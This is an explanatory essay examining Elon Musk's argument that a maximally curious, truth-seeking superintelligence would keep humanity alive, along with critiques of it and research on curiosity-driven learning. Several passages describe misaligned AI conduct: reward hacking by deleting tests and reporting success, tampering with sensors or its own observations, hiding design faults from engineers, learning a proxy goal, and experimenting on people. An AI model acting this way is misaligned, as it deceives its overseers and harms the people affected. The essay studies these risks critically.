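# Elon Musk's claim that a maximally truth-seeking, curious AI is the safest kind

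## What does Musk claim, and how has the claim changed since 2023?

Elon Musk has argued since 2023 that the safest way to build an extremely powerful AI is to make it want, above everything else, to understand the universe. He reasons that such an AI would find a world with people more interesting than one without them, and so would have its own reason to keep people alive. He thinks this is safer than programming the AI with moral rules or training it to say only what is politically acceptable. In July 2023 he launched a company, xAI, with the stated goal of understanding the universe.

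### Background and terms

Musk's argument concerns superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. He also speaks of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means an AI at least as smart as a human. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or people generally, want. Musk's alignment plan is unusual because the goal he would give the AI doesn't mention human welfare, though he expects human welfare to follow from it.

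Musk helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left after conflicts with its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its board (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, 2023). He set up xAI, which developed the chatbot Grok, as a competitor. In early 2026 he merged xAI with SpaceX, making Grok a SpaceX product. The New York Times called the merged company the most valuable private company on earth, according to KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It*.

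Musk switches between several words that mean different things. An AI is truthful when its statements match the world, and honest when they match its beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong. It is truth-seeking when it tries to make its beliefs accurate, though it may still report them dishonestly. It is curious when it wants to learn what it does not know. Musk uses "maximally curious" for an AI whose overriding goal is to understand the universe.

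For example, suppose a geologist believes there is gold under a hill and tells a mining company so. She is honest, but if there is no gold, her statement is not truthful. If she drills more holes to check, she is truth-seeking, even if she then hides the result from the shareholders. If she also drills where nobody hopes to find gold, just to learn what is down there, she is curious.

### The claim by date

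The first trace of the claim is Musk's tweet of 17 February 2023, "What we need is TruthGPT", reproduced in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. Two months later, he told Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, that he was going to start a "maximum truth-seeking AI". Fortune (2023) dates the interview to 13 April, and Fox aired it the following Monday. Reuters' *Elon Musk says he will start ‘TruthGPT’ AI* quotes him as saying that this "might be the best path to safety", since such an AI would be "unlikely to annihilate humans" because they are an interesting part of what it would be trying to understand. He compared this restraint to human efforts to protect chimpanzees, according to ForkLog's *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT*. He also accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", as Gizmodo Australia reported. At this stage, his safety claim was only about avoiding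 extinction, and he hedged it with "might" and "unlikely".

Musk gave the fuller and better-known version in two talks in July 2023 on Twitter Spaces, the live audio feature of the site now called X. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critical blog post written days later, quotes from both. Musk said the AI should be "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" and would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is so much more interesting than the alternative. He also said that "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars." In the 14 July talk, which Shin reported, he offered the theory that "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and added that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids together were probably less interesting than people.

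Both comparisons are between humanity and lifeless rock. Neither includes anything else a superintelligence might turn the Earth into, a gap Musk's interviewers came back to in 2026.

Musk also mixed together truth-seeking, honesty and curiosity in the July talk. According to xAI's own summary, which a user reposted in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he wanted an AGI that would minimise the error between what it thinks is true and what is actually true, which is truth-seeking in the strict sense. He also promised honesty, saying that xAI would let its AI state what it believes to be true, and he expected criticism for it. Both differ from curiosity, the trait that is supposed to protect people.

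By November 2025, Musk's list of values had grown. In an interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post, he named "truth and beauty and curiosity" as the three most important things for an AI, with the pursuit of truth first. Asked about beauty, he said only that it is hard to describe but "you know it when you see it". He still argued that a curious AI would support humanity, because it would find "the continuation, if not the prosperity of humanity" more interesting to watch than wiping people out, a wording that commits more firmly to survival than to prosperity.

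In the same conversation, while talking about falling birth rates, Musk said that a larger human population has more consciousness and is more likely to work out the nature of the universe. By this reasoning, people are worth keeping because they contribute to the inquiry, whereas in 2023 he had argued for keeping them as something for the AI to study.

Musk combined the two lines of thought in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The Dwarkesh Podcast released it on 5 February 2026 as *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026). Musk tried to derive his whole argument from xAI's mission of understanding the universe. He argued that a mind must exist and be curious to do this, and that it also needs intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness. An AI with this goal would therefore want more intelligence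 in the universe, of more kinds and with a longer probable lifespan. Concern for humanity follows as a "corollary", because a curious AI would try to find out, among other things, where humanity will go, and so would care about carrying humanity into the future.

Patel replied that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three separate goals, and used examples involving chimpanzees, robots and physicists under dictatorships to distinguish them. Musk said the first goal includes the other two. He added that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, most of them copies of one another, and that the AI would lose all the information humanity carries.

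In that interview, Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and that humans would at some point have less than 1% of all intelligence. He told Patel that with a million times more machine intelligence than biological, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control", and that the most people can do is try to give the AI the right values beforehand. Safety would then depend on those values, which makes it more important that his argument for truth-seeking and curiosity is right. He wanted humans to be "along for the ride", and named Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live comfortably among far more intelligent machines, as the closest picture of a future that goes well.

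On this view, nobody can correct a mistake in the goal once the AI is powerful enough. The goal has also widened since 2023, from an interest in humanity to the spread of intelligence and consciousness in general, of which humans would be a very small part. Musk seemed to sense that this wider goal might neglect humans. He said, half joking, that he would remind Grok who its "daddy" was and tell it not to forget to expand human consciousness. The reminder would be unnecessary if concern for humans followed from wanting to understand the universe.

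### Why Musk rejects the alternatives

Musk has two reasons for thinking that other approaches are worse. The first, which he gave in July 2023, is that anyone who programs an AI with morality has to ask "whose morality" it will be. Astral Codex Ten rejects his plan as a whole but expresses the same discomfort with fixing one culture's values in a machine.

Musk said that even a morality everyone accepted might turn into its opposite when programmed into an AI. He called this the Waluigi problem, after the evil counterpart of the hero Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. "If you program Luigi, you inherently get Waluigi", he said, and he worried about OpenAI teaching its models that "this is good, and that's not good". As Astral Codex Ten explains the idea, training an AI towards a goal amounts to teaching it a direction, which a small disturbance could reverse. An AI with a detailed picture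 of good conduct already has most of what it needs to picture bad conduct in detail. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this happens much in practice and sees no reason why a curious AI would be immune.

Musk's second reason concerns lying, and he usually explains it with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Stanley Kubrick's film and Arthur C. Clarke's novel. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, turns on its crew and refuses to open the pod bay doors to let an astronaut back in. As Musk told the story to Patel, HAL had orders to take the astronauts to the monolith, an alien object, but also to keep them from learning what it was. Bringing them there dead satisfied both orders. Musk concludes that people should not make an AI lie. He thinks that making an AI "politically correct" creates the same kind of conflict and could make it "go insane and do terrible things".

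Musk also told Kamath the story, but as part of a different argument. In The Singju Post's transcript, he described the danger as an AI that people force to *believe* falsehoods, and paraphrased Voltaire as saying that those who believe absurdities can commit atrocities. He added that an AI trained on the internet would absorb lies from all the propaganda there without anyone forcing it to.

These are separate worries. In Musk's telling, HAL has no false beliefs. It knows what the monolith is, and the trouble comes from an order to conceal it. An AI that believes propaganda may report its beliefs honestly, but those beliefs are wrong. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, which matters when testing whether either argument holds.

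### The argument in four premises

Musk has never set the argument out formally, but the statements above fit together as four premises:

1. The goal can be installed. Developers are able to build an AI whose overriding goal really is to understand the universe.
2. Humanity interests such an AI more than humanity's absence.
3. That interest leads the AI to keep humanity alive and flourishing.
4. The alternatives, such as programmed morality or an AI that has to lie, are more dangerous.

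Musk is unsure of premise 1. He told Patel, "I'm not saying the AI will necessarily adhere to its mission", and argued only that trying is better than not trying. He treats premise 2 as close to obvious, at least when humanity is compared with rocks.

His position on premise 3 is less clear. In April 2023 he called annihilation unlikely. In 2026, when Patel asked why a truth-seeking Grok would care about human consciousness, Musk answered that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties". Moments later he said that any AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, "or else that AI is not adhering to its mission". Taken literally, this makes much of premise 3 true by definition. If an AI lost interest in people, that would mean it had never properly had the goal. All the risk to people would then move back into premise 1, without getting any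 smaller.

Premise 4 makes the conclusion comparative. Musk calls his plan the best he can think of, so someone could accept premise 4 in full and still consider the plan quite dangerous, or even expect it to fail.

The premises also depend on different qualities in the AI. Premises 2 and 3 need curiosity, and the HAL argument under premise 4 is about honesty. When Musk says that an AI must be rigorously truth-seeking to discover new physics, he is talking about accurate beliefs. Success in giving an AI one of these qualities is weak evidence that it has the others.

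### Remarks that strain the claim

Some of Musk's statements in 2026 are hard to reconcile with this claim. In January, after worldwide criticism of Grok's use to make obscene images of women and children, he posted that Grok "should have a moral constitution", as Sharma (2026) reported in *"Grok should have a moral constitution," says Elon Musk*. A moral constitution is a written statement of the principles an AI should follow, so it raises Musk's own question from 2023 about whose morality to use. Two days after that report, Storyboard18's *Elon Musk mocks Anthropic's AI ethics push* (2026) described him ridiculing such a document, the constitution that the AI company Anthropic had updated for its chatbot Claude. A short set of rules for a consumer chatbot could coexist with curiosity as the deeper goal of a later superintelligence, but the safety plan would then no longer rely on curiosity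 alone, and someone would still have to write the rules.

In August Musk offered another source of values for Grok, SpaceX's own employees. In a recording of a company meeting that SpaceX posted, he told them that Grok would learn from internal company data. "In a way, it will be trained on you", he said, according to the Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). He said employees should think of themselves as Grok's parents and presented it as a good thing that Grok would inherit their thoughts, ideas and beliefs. This may well be a good way to teach an AI to build rockets, but it would base Grok's morality on that of SpaceX's staff. A truth-seeking AI would also have to be willing to discard inherited beliefs that turned out to be false.

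A few days later Musk addressed the staff of Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, he told them that his AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, adds from the same report that Musk said AI will inevitably become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX must build it before others do. The wording is second-hand, because The Information relied on five anonymous insiders (Pearl 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*).

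Landymore finds the reasoning senseless, because it should not matter who first builds something that nobody can control. The four premises answer this objection: if only the values set at the start count, it matters a great deal who sets them. The first half of the remark only repeats what Musk had told Patel in February. The reasoning has other weaknesses. A company racing to catch up has less time to make sure premise 1 holds, and that is the premise Musk is least sure of. He had also objected in 2023, as Shin reported, to a "unipolar" future in which one company monopolises AI.

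Four weeks after the Cursor meeting, Musk endorsed slowing AI development rather than racing. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow the improvement of AI models. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Amodei feared AI systems able to improve themselves would advance beyond their makers' ability to control them. Altman agreed at some length. Musk's entire reply was "Dario is right", as quoted in Brewster (2026), *'Dario is right'*.

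This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Musk had said in July 2023 that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. According to xAI's summary in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he also accepted a little delay for safety. Someone can want every developer to slow down and still keep building AI while the others do. But Amodei wants time so that humans can stay in control, and Musk had said seven months earlier that in the long run they cannot. For Musk, a slowdown could only give people time to get the AI's values right before they lose control. It would be odd for him to need that time if he were confident that curiosity alone would make AI safe.

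## Would a superintelligence driven by curiosity keep humans alive and well?

Suppose xAI builds a superintelligence that wants, above everything else, to understand the universe. Premise 1 of Musk's argument would then be true. He would still need premise 2, that such an AI would find a world with humans more interesting than one without them, and premise 3, that this interest would lead it to keep people alive and flourishing.

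### The case for sparing humanity

A curious AI would have some good reasons to leave people alone. Nobody has found another civilisation, so an AI that wants to know how civilisations work has only one to study. Destroying it would be irreversible, and therefore foolish for an AI that can't foresee which questions will interest it in ten thousand years.

A superintelligence would also give up little energy by sparing humanity. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. Human bodies use about 100 watts each, so the whole population could live on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

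Yudkowsky, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, doesn't find these numbers comforting. He compares the AI to the billionaire Bernard Arnault. The same fraction of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Likewise, an AI that could easily spare Earth would still need a reason to do so. But Yudkowsky was answering people who think superintelligences will ignore Earth because the solar system is so large. Musk's argument is better than theirs because his AI would want something that humans provide. Even a faint interest in humans might be enough, since keeping them would take so little of the AI's resources.

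Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who helped lay the groundwork for modern neural networks, made a similar argument before Musk. He had worked on artificial curiosity since 1990 and spoke about it in 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares describe his argument in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the online supplement to their book. Schmidhuber wanted to give a superintelligence the single goal of finding simple explanations for everything it observes. Good science offers simple explanations, and people often find simplicity beautiful in art. Since humans produce both science and art, he expected the AI to find humans fascinating and protect them.

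Schmidhuber's own forecasts are less favorable to people than Musk's. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he wrote that some AIs would remain fascinated with life, "at least as long as they don't fully understand it", but that most would care more about space, which has far more energy and material. He told an interviewer in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligent AIs would be mostly interested in one another, as frogs are in other frogs. He didn't expect them to kill people for being less intelligent, any more than people set out to kill all the ants. On this view, people would survive mainly because the AIs would have more reason to be elsewhere. But Schmidhuber also expects the AIs to transform the whole solar system, and then Earth would keep its sunlight only if they made a deliberate effort to leave it.

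### More interesting than what?

An AI with the power to wipe out humanity could also build something in its place, so it would have to compare people with everything else it could make from the same material. Musk usually compares humanity with bare rock. When Patel asked him in February 2026 whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms, he said "we're more interesting than rocks". Patel answered that people are not as interesting as what the AI could turn them into. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, doesn't know whether humans are more interesting than sentient lizard-people, but he thinks the lizard-people would start to sound more appealing after a thousand years of studying humans.

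In his answer to Patel, Musk said he expects robots to make up most of what colonises the galaxy. But he thinks understanding the universe takes different types of intelligence, not just more of one type, so a few more identical robots wouldn't make up for the information lost with humanity. Patel replied that the AI could make a million varieties of robot and give them their own star systems, while humans stay on Earth. Musk didn't respond to this and moved on to whether humans would be in control.

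Patel's scenario weakens premise 2, because an AI that values variety can produce as much of it as it likes without people's help. The scenario also partly supports Musk, since humans still exist in it as one variety among a million. An AI that collects kinds of mind has a reason to keep each kind. But it may not need eight billion people, since it might learn nearly as much from a few million.

At the 2009 conference, Yudkowsky told Schmidhuber about a stranger alternative. An AI that only wants simple explanations could build huge numbers of devices that each generate complicated observations from a simple hidden rule and then reveal the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would satisfy the AI's goal thousands or millions of times more often than conversations with people, even if it looked hollow to a human.

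I think this is a stronger objection to Schmidhuber than to Musk.

 An AI that sets itself puzzles learns nothing new about the universe outside them, and Musk wants it to understand what is really there.

### Copies instead of people

Even an AI that cares about humans in particular might not need living ones. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles and run simulations from then on. The simulated people could be as crude as the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than sets of traffic preferences. He predicts, half in jest, that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the inconvenient originals and experiment on the copies. Eventually it would tire of the copies too and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

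Musk's point about lost information doesn't answer this, because a good enough record would preserve the information. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values humanity as a piece of history and keeps people's brains in amber, or a file listing where all their atoms used to be. Yudkowsky's Arnault example also applies. Even if Arnault would enjoy the stranger's cookie enough to value it at $77, he won't pay that much if he can get the same cookie for less elsewhere. Similarly, a curious AI may need fewer resources to simulate humans than to keep them alive.

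Suppose, using invented numbers, that Earth yields 1 unit of information as bare rock, 100 units with humanity left alone, and 10,000 units if the AI scans everyone and turns the planet into computers that simulate them. Musk's comparison holds, since 100 is far more than 1. But an AI that maximizes information will choose the 10,000, and the people will die. It would spare them only if leaving them alone yielded more than 10,000 units, which would require living people to provide a great deal of information that simulations of them could not.

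Real people might still hold some interest for an AI that could simulate them. A simulation can leave things out, and the AI could find the gaps only by checking its simulated people against real ones. But this gives it a reason to keep only a sample of humans, perhaps just until the simulation passes every test.

Musk's better reply is that the AI could use other planets. Jupiter has over 300 times the mass of Earth, and if scanning people doesn't kill them, the AI could run its simulations there. Whether it spares Earth then depends on how much it would gain by converting Earth as well. If it already has so many simulations that another planet's worth adds only 50 units, it does better to leave humanity alone, which is worth 100. If every additional planet adds another 10,000, it does better to convert Earth too.

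So premise 2 depends largely on whether the AI runs out of better uses for matter and energy. Musk assumes that it does in his remark about scope. That is plausible if the AI can only make more copies of the same robot, but much less plausible if it is a superintelligence that can keep inventing new kinds of mind to build and study.

### Understanding people and losing interest in them

Musk told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. But the easiest way to settle that question is to wipe humanity out. People are hard to predict, so a universe without them is easier to understand. Musk could reply that killing people doesn't explain them, and that an AI that did so would never learn what they would have done next. His words fit both an AI that wants to learn as many truths as possible, which has some reason to keep humanity, and one that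 wants as few open questions as possible, which has a reason to get rid of it.

Even an AI that wants to learn about people may stop once it has learned what it wanted to know. Alexander points out that scientists have occasionally built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to other experiments, such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Schmidhuber said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, that AIs would be fascinated by life at first but, like anybody, would lose interest once they understood it.

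Musk can answer that humanity, unlike a rat colony, keeps producing new things to understand. Human history is still unfolding, and the AI may be able to learn how it continues only by watching. This is a fair point, and the AI's interest could keep people alive for a long time. For premise 3 to hold, however, that interest has to last as long as people want to live, even as everything else the AI finds or builds competes for its attention.

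Later in the same conversation with Patel, Musk speculated that the world may be a simulation, and that whoever runs it will shut it down if it becomes boring, because people do the same with their own simulations. "As long as we're interesting, they'll keep paying the bills", he said. He was partly joking, but he was describing beings who keep humanity only because it interests them, and he assumed they would end it when it stopped doing so. A maximally curious AI would have much the same relationship to people.

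### Interest and care

A further problem for premise 3 is that a curious AI might treat people badly even if they stayed interesting forever. Alexander observes that plenty of scientists find fruit flies fascinating, and it "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness. It might want to see both, and let half the world flourish while the other half suffers as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and poke them to see what they do. Humans already treat guinea pigs and other laboratory animals this way to gain knowledge. An AI that wanted to experiment on people would also have a motive to gain power over them first, since few would volunteer.

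The best reply is that experiments can spoil what they are meant to study. A biologist has to watch wolves in the wild to learn how they live there, and an AI can't learn how a civilisation develops by studying people in captivity. Musk seems to have something like this in mind when he says that it would be more interesting to see humanity "grow and prosper". But observation alone is a poor way to identify causes, so scientists also run experiments. A superintelligence could observe the people on one continent and experiment on those on another. Human researchers hold back from many informative experiments because they or their regulators care about the subjects, but curiosity alone doesn't give an AI that reason to hold back.

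Patel observed to Musk that humans are trying to understand the universe and yet aren't expanding the range of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen not to, and have made protected zones for them. Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans after AGI. Musk said that an AI with the right values, such as Grok, would care about expanding human civilisation.

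Musk's comparison with chimpanzees gives his claim little support. People set up reserves largely because they care about the animals, whereas they have kept chimpanzees in laboratory cages to gain knowledge. A reserve is also only a modest success, because the animals survive on whatever land people can spare and have no say in the matter.

Patel also asked why an AI that seeks the truth in physics should have good values in general. Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries, he said, and nobody would want them to become more and more powerful as a result. Musk answered that these physicists must have been very truth-seeking to get things to work, and that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. He gave the example of Wernher von Braun. According to Musk, the Nazis put him on death row for saying he wanted to go to the moon, not make weapons, and released him only because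 he was their best rocket engineer. Patel replied that von Braun then helped the Nazis. Musk said that someone who can't escape a system will do physics within it.

This concedes most of what Patel was arguing. Even if von Braun never believed in Nazism, he built rockets that killed people in London and Antwerp. If Musk is right about his motives, von Braun is also a fairly close match for the AI Musk wants, since he had a passion for exploring space and an excellent grasp of physics. Those qualities didn't protect the people his rockets hit. Musk could object that a superintelligence, unlike von Braun, would have no masters to obey. That would remove one source of bad orders, but it wouldn't make the AI care about the people in its way.

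### Alive, well and free

Musk's critics and defenders often argue about whether a curious AI would kill everyone, but under premise 3, people would do more than survive. Musk said in 2023 that he hoped for an age of plenty with no shortage of goods and services. Alexander asks why a maximally curious AI would provide one. People kept in a tank or used as a control group would be alive, but not necessarily well.

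Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that a superintelligence that put truth first would kill people, because keeping humans happy, healthy and free is an inefficient way to produce truths. Food, homes, holidays and old age all use resources that could go into telescopes and computers. Musk told Kamath that a larger population is more likely to work out the nature of the universe, which suggests the reply that people are useful as fellow investigators. That may be true today, but it is hard to reconcile with his forecast that humans will have less than 1% of all intelligence, since the AI could then do nearly all of the investigating without them.

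Freedom is the one part of a good life that a curious AI might have some reason to protect. People who make their own choices are harder to predict than people who follow a script, so the AI may learn more from them. But it would have no such reason to respect choices that got in the way of its research, such as refusing to take part or trying to build a rival AI.

Summing up Musk's position, Patel said Musk was in some sense a "doomer" (someone who expects AI to end badly for humans) and that the AI "just keeps us around because we're interesting". Musk answered that he was only trying to be realistic.

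Alexander would rather keep the AI under human control. If Musk built an AI that followed orders, he could order it to be maximally curious, and if it began to vivisect people, he could tell it to stop. If he makes curiosity the overriding goal from the start, nobody, including him, will be able to change it later. An AI that follows orders is also dangerous, because whoever gives the orders could become a dictator. Alexander appreciates that Musk doesn't want that position, but by making curiosity the overriding goal, Musk would still be choosing for everyone.

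## Can an AI be trained to care about truth above all else?

Premise 1 of Musk's argument is that developers can build an AI whose overriding goal is to understand the universe. They would first have to define that goal precisely enough for a training program to score the AI on it. Researchers have tried to define curiosity this way since about 1990, and their definitions lead to very different behaviour.

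### What counts as curiosity

Curious agents usually learn through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Normally the reward comes from outside the agent, like points in a game, but a curious agent gets some or all of its reward from its own learning.

One option is to reward prediction error. The agent forecasts what it will observe next, and its reward is the squared gap between the forecast and the observation. Another option is to reward information gain, which is how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

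information gain = average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability), weighted by the new beliefs

The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the observation changes nothing.

Suppose an agent predicts flips of a fair coin, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its best forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 however the coin lands, so the squared error is 0.25. More flips can't improve the forecast, so an agent rewarded for its squared error would earn 0.25 on every flip forever.

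Now suppose the agent wants information about the coin's bias θ, its chance of heads, and at first considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the first flip is heads, each value of θ becomes 2θ times as probable as before, and the information gain is ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats. A thousand flips together yield about 3 nats. By then the agent knows the bias to within a few percentage points, and one more flip adds only about 0.0005 nats on average, so the agent would do better to look at something else.

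An agent that seeks prediction error is attracted to noise, so it might prefer static to people. One that seeks information loses interest in whatever it has learned, so it has a reason to keep people around only while they still teach it something. Both are problems for Musk's claim that a curious AI is the safest kind.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested error-seeking curiosity in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents received no reward for scoring points, yet one version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the agent tried to stay alive because dying brought back a wall of bricks it could already predict.

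The same researchers also built a maze with a reward in the furthest of nine rooms. Agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to find the reward, and agents without one never did. Then the researchers added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the reward consistently.

One remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning the drop in prediction error since the agent last updated its model. Flipping a fair coin then brings no reward, because the error stays at 0.25. Hou and colleagues built an agent like this, and it explored noisy mazes better than the agents they compared it with. But they still describe the noisy television as an open problem, because an agent can't easily tell whether more data would reduce its uncertainty.

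### Ideal seekers of knowledge

Theorists have gone further with idealised agents that have unlimited computing power. Laurent Orseau, a French AI researcher, admitted that the knowledge-seeking agent he designed in 2011 might stare at a television showing static forever (Muehlhauser, 2013, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*). Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this by giving the agent the goal of gaining information. They showed that the new agent doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never escape. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates the difference in a small grid world with a source of random noise next to the starting square. The older kinds of agent stay to watch the noise, while the information-seeking agent explores.

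Knowledge-seekers may also be unusually hard to corrupt. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine an agent with a "delusion box" that lets it rewrite what its senses report. A reinforcement learner uses the box to show itself the maximum reward. An agent with a fixed goal uses it to make the goal appear achieved. An agent designed to predict its observations uses it to make them simple enough to predict without error. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, since it can learn nothing from messages it wrote itself.

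This is the best formal support for Musk's choice of goal, although Ring and Orseau's arguments are mostly informal. It also shows that the exact wording of the goal matters a lot. In July 2023 Musk described the goal as minimising the error in the AI's beliefs. But a training program can compare beliefs only with observations, not with the truth itself, and an AI that only wants its forecasts to match its observations is the kind that would blind itself.

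The knowledge-seeker also avoids only traps that would stop it from learning, and has no similar reason to avoid a disaster for somebody else. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how dangerous thorough exploration can be for reinforcement learners that are certain to end up acting as well as possible in any computable environment. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because an action it has given up on might be the one that leads to perfect reward forever. They prove that, unless near-perfect reward forever is available, every possible event eventually either happens or moves permanently out of the agent's reach. They focus on the agent's own destruction, but the theorem covers any event that would show up in its observations, which could include the destruction of the people around it.

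The theorem is about agents that seek reward, so it may not apply to an agent that seeks only knowledge. It also gives no timescale for any of this. Cohen and colleagues' solution is an agent that explores only by letting a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its actions. Musk's superintelligence would have no such mentor, since he expects people to lose control of it.

Today's chatbots are a long way from any of these agents. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, argues that agents built on language models explore by chance. A curious agent would predict how the world will respond to its actions, choose the actions that should teach it most, correct its predictions and keep what it learned. A typical language-model agent tries out varied ideas, but its underlying model doesn't change. The paper leaves open whether some learning of the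 right kind happens inside the model during a conversation. If its argument is right, a more capable chatbot isn't necessarily closer to being a maximally curious AI.

### Rewarding curiosity without creating it

Even if xAI settles on a good definition, it still has to get the goal into the AI, and training can reward only what the AI does. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander imagines that Musk rewards an AI whenever it acts curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to Neptune's moons and passes every test of curiosity. But it may have learned a different goal that produces the same behaviour.

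For example, the AI may want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. While it is weak, this goal leads it to explore. Once it is powerful enough, it could meet the goal by destroying the solar system, because it would then know everything about the empty space that remained. Or it may be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it is studying. Or it may want complexity, and replace people with random noise. All these AIs would score the same in training as one with the curiosity Musk wants.

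Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that training an AI for truth-seeking isn't a way of making it robustly care about truth. They compare this to human appetite. Our ancestors' tastes led them to eat fairly healthy meals on the savannah, but the same tastes lead people to eat Oreos now that they're available. An AI's training may likewise produce good behaviour only until the AI has more options.

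Every developer has this problem, whatever goal they choose. Alexander gives several reasons it may be worse for Musk, besides his not being able to take the goal back later. Companies can practise on AIs that follow orders because those are already useful for office work, but a maximally curious AI is less useful there. Some researchers hope to ask an AI slightly smarter than people to solve alignment, but a maximally curious one might prefer to study insects. Alexander also suspects, though he calls this speculative, that getting the goal slightly wrong is especially bad with curiosity, because the resulting AI might want to vivisect people.

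### Reality as the judge

When Patel asked him about reward hacking, Musk proposed checking an AI's answers against the physical world. Reward hacking means earning the reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Developers often train an AI on problems with a verifier, a program that checks whether the answer is right. If the task is to write software that passes a test, the AI may delete the test and report success. Patel said people can catch this now, but won't be able to once an AI designs rocket engines that nobody else understands.

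"Reality is the best verifier," Musk replied, adding that physics is the one thing you can't fool. If the AI designs a technology, engineers can build it and see whether it works. If it claims to have discovered new physics, they can run an experiment.

Rocket tests are a good way to train an AI engineer. The AI has to get a lot of physics right, because a persuasive argument won't stop a badly designed rocket from exploding. But Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people. An engine test shows whether the engine runs, but not whether the AI described the design honestly or hid a fault that will appear on the twentieth flight. Musk answered that "humans get fooled as it is by other humans all the time", which is true but concedes that an AI trained this way could still deceive people.

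Training an AI against physical results has another weakness, which Ring and Orseau illustrate with a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own observations. Although an AI can't fool physics, it can fool the sensors that measure the results. If it cares about its reward rather than what the reward measures, it could do as well by tampering with the sensors as by building a better engine. It would refrain only if it already wanted knowledge for its own sake, which the training was supposed to achieve.

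When Patel asked how xAI would solve reward hacking, Musk also proposed "debuggers", tools for looking inside the AI and tracing a mistake to its origin, down to single neurons if necessary. Engineers could then see whether an error or attempted deception came from the original training data or a later stage of training. He praised Anthropic's work on this and called the problem solvable.

Such tools would help with premise 1 more than anything else Musk proposes, because they might distinguish an AI that wants the truth from one that only behaves as if it did, but they aren't ready yet. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors based on this method, but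 the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### Does lying make an AI dangerous?

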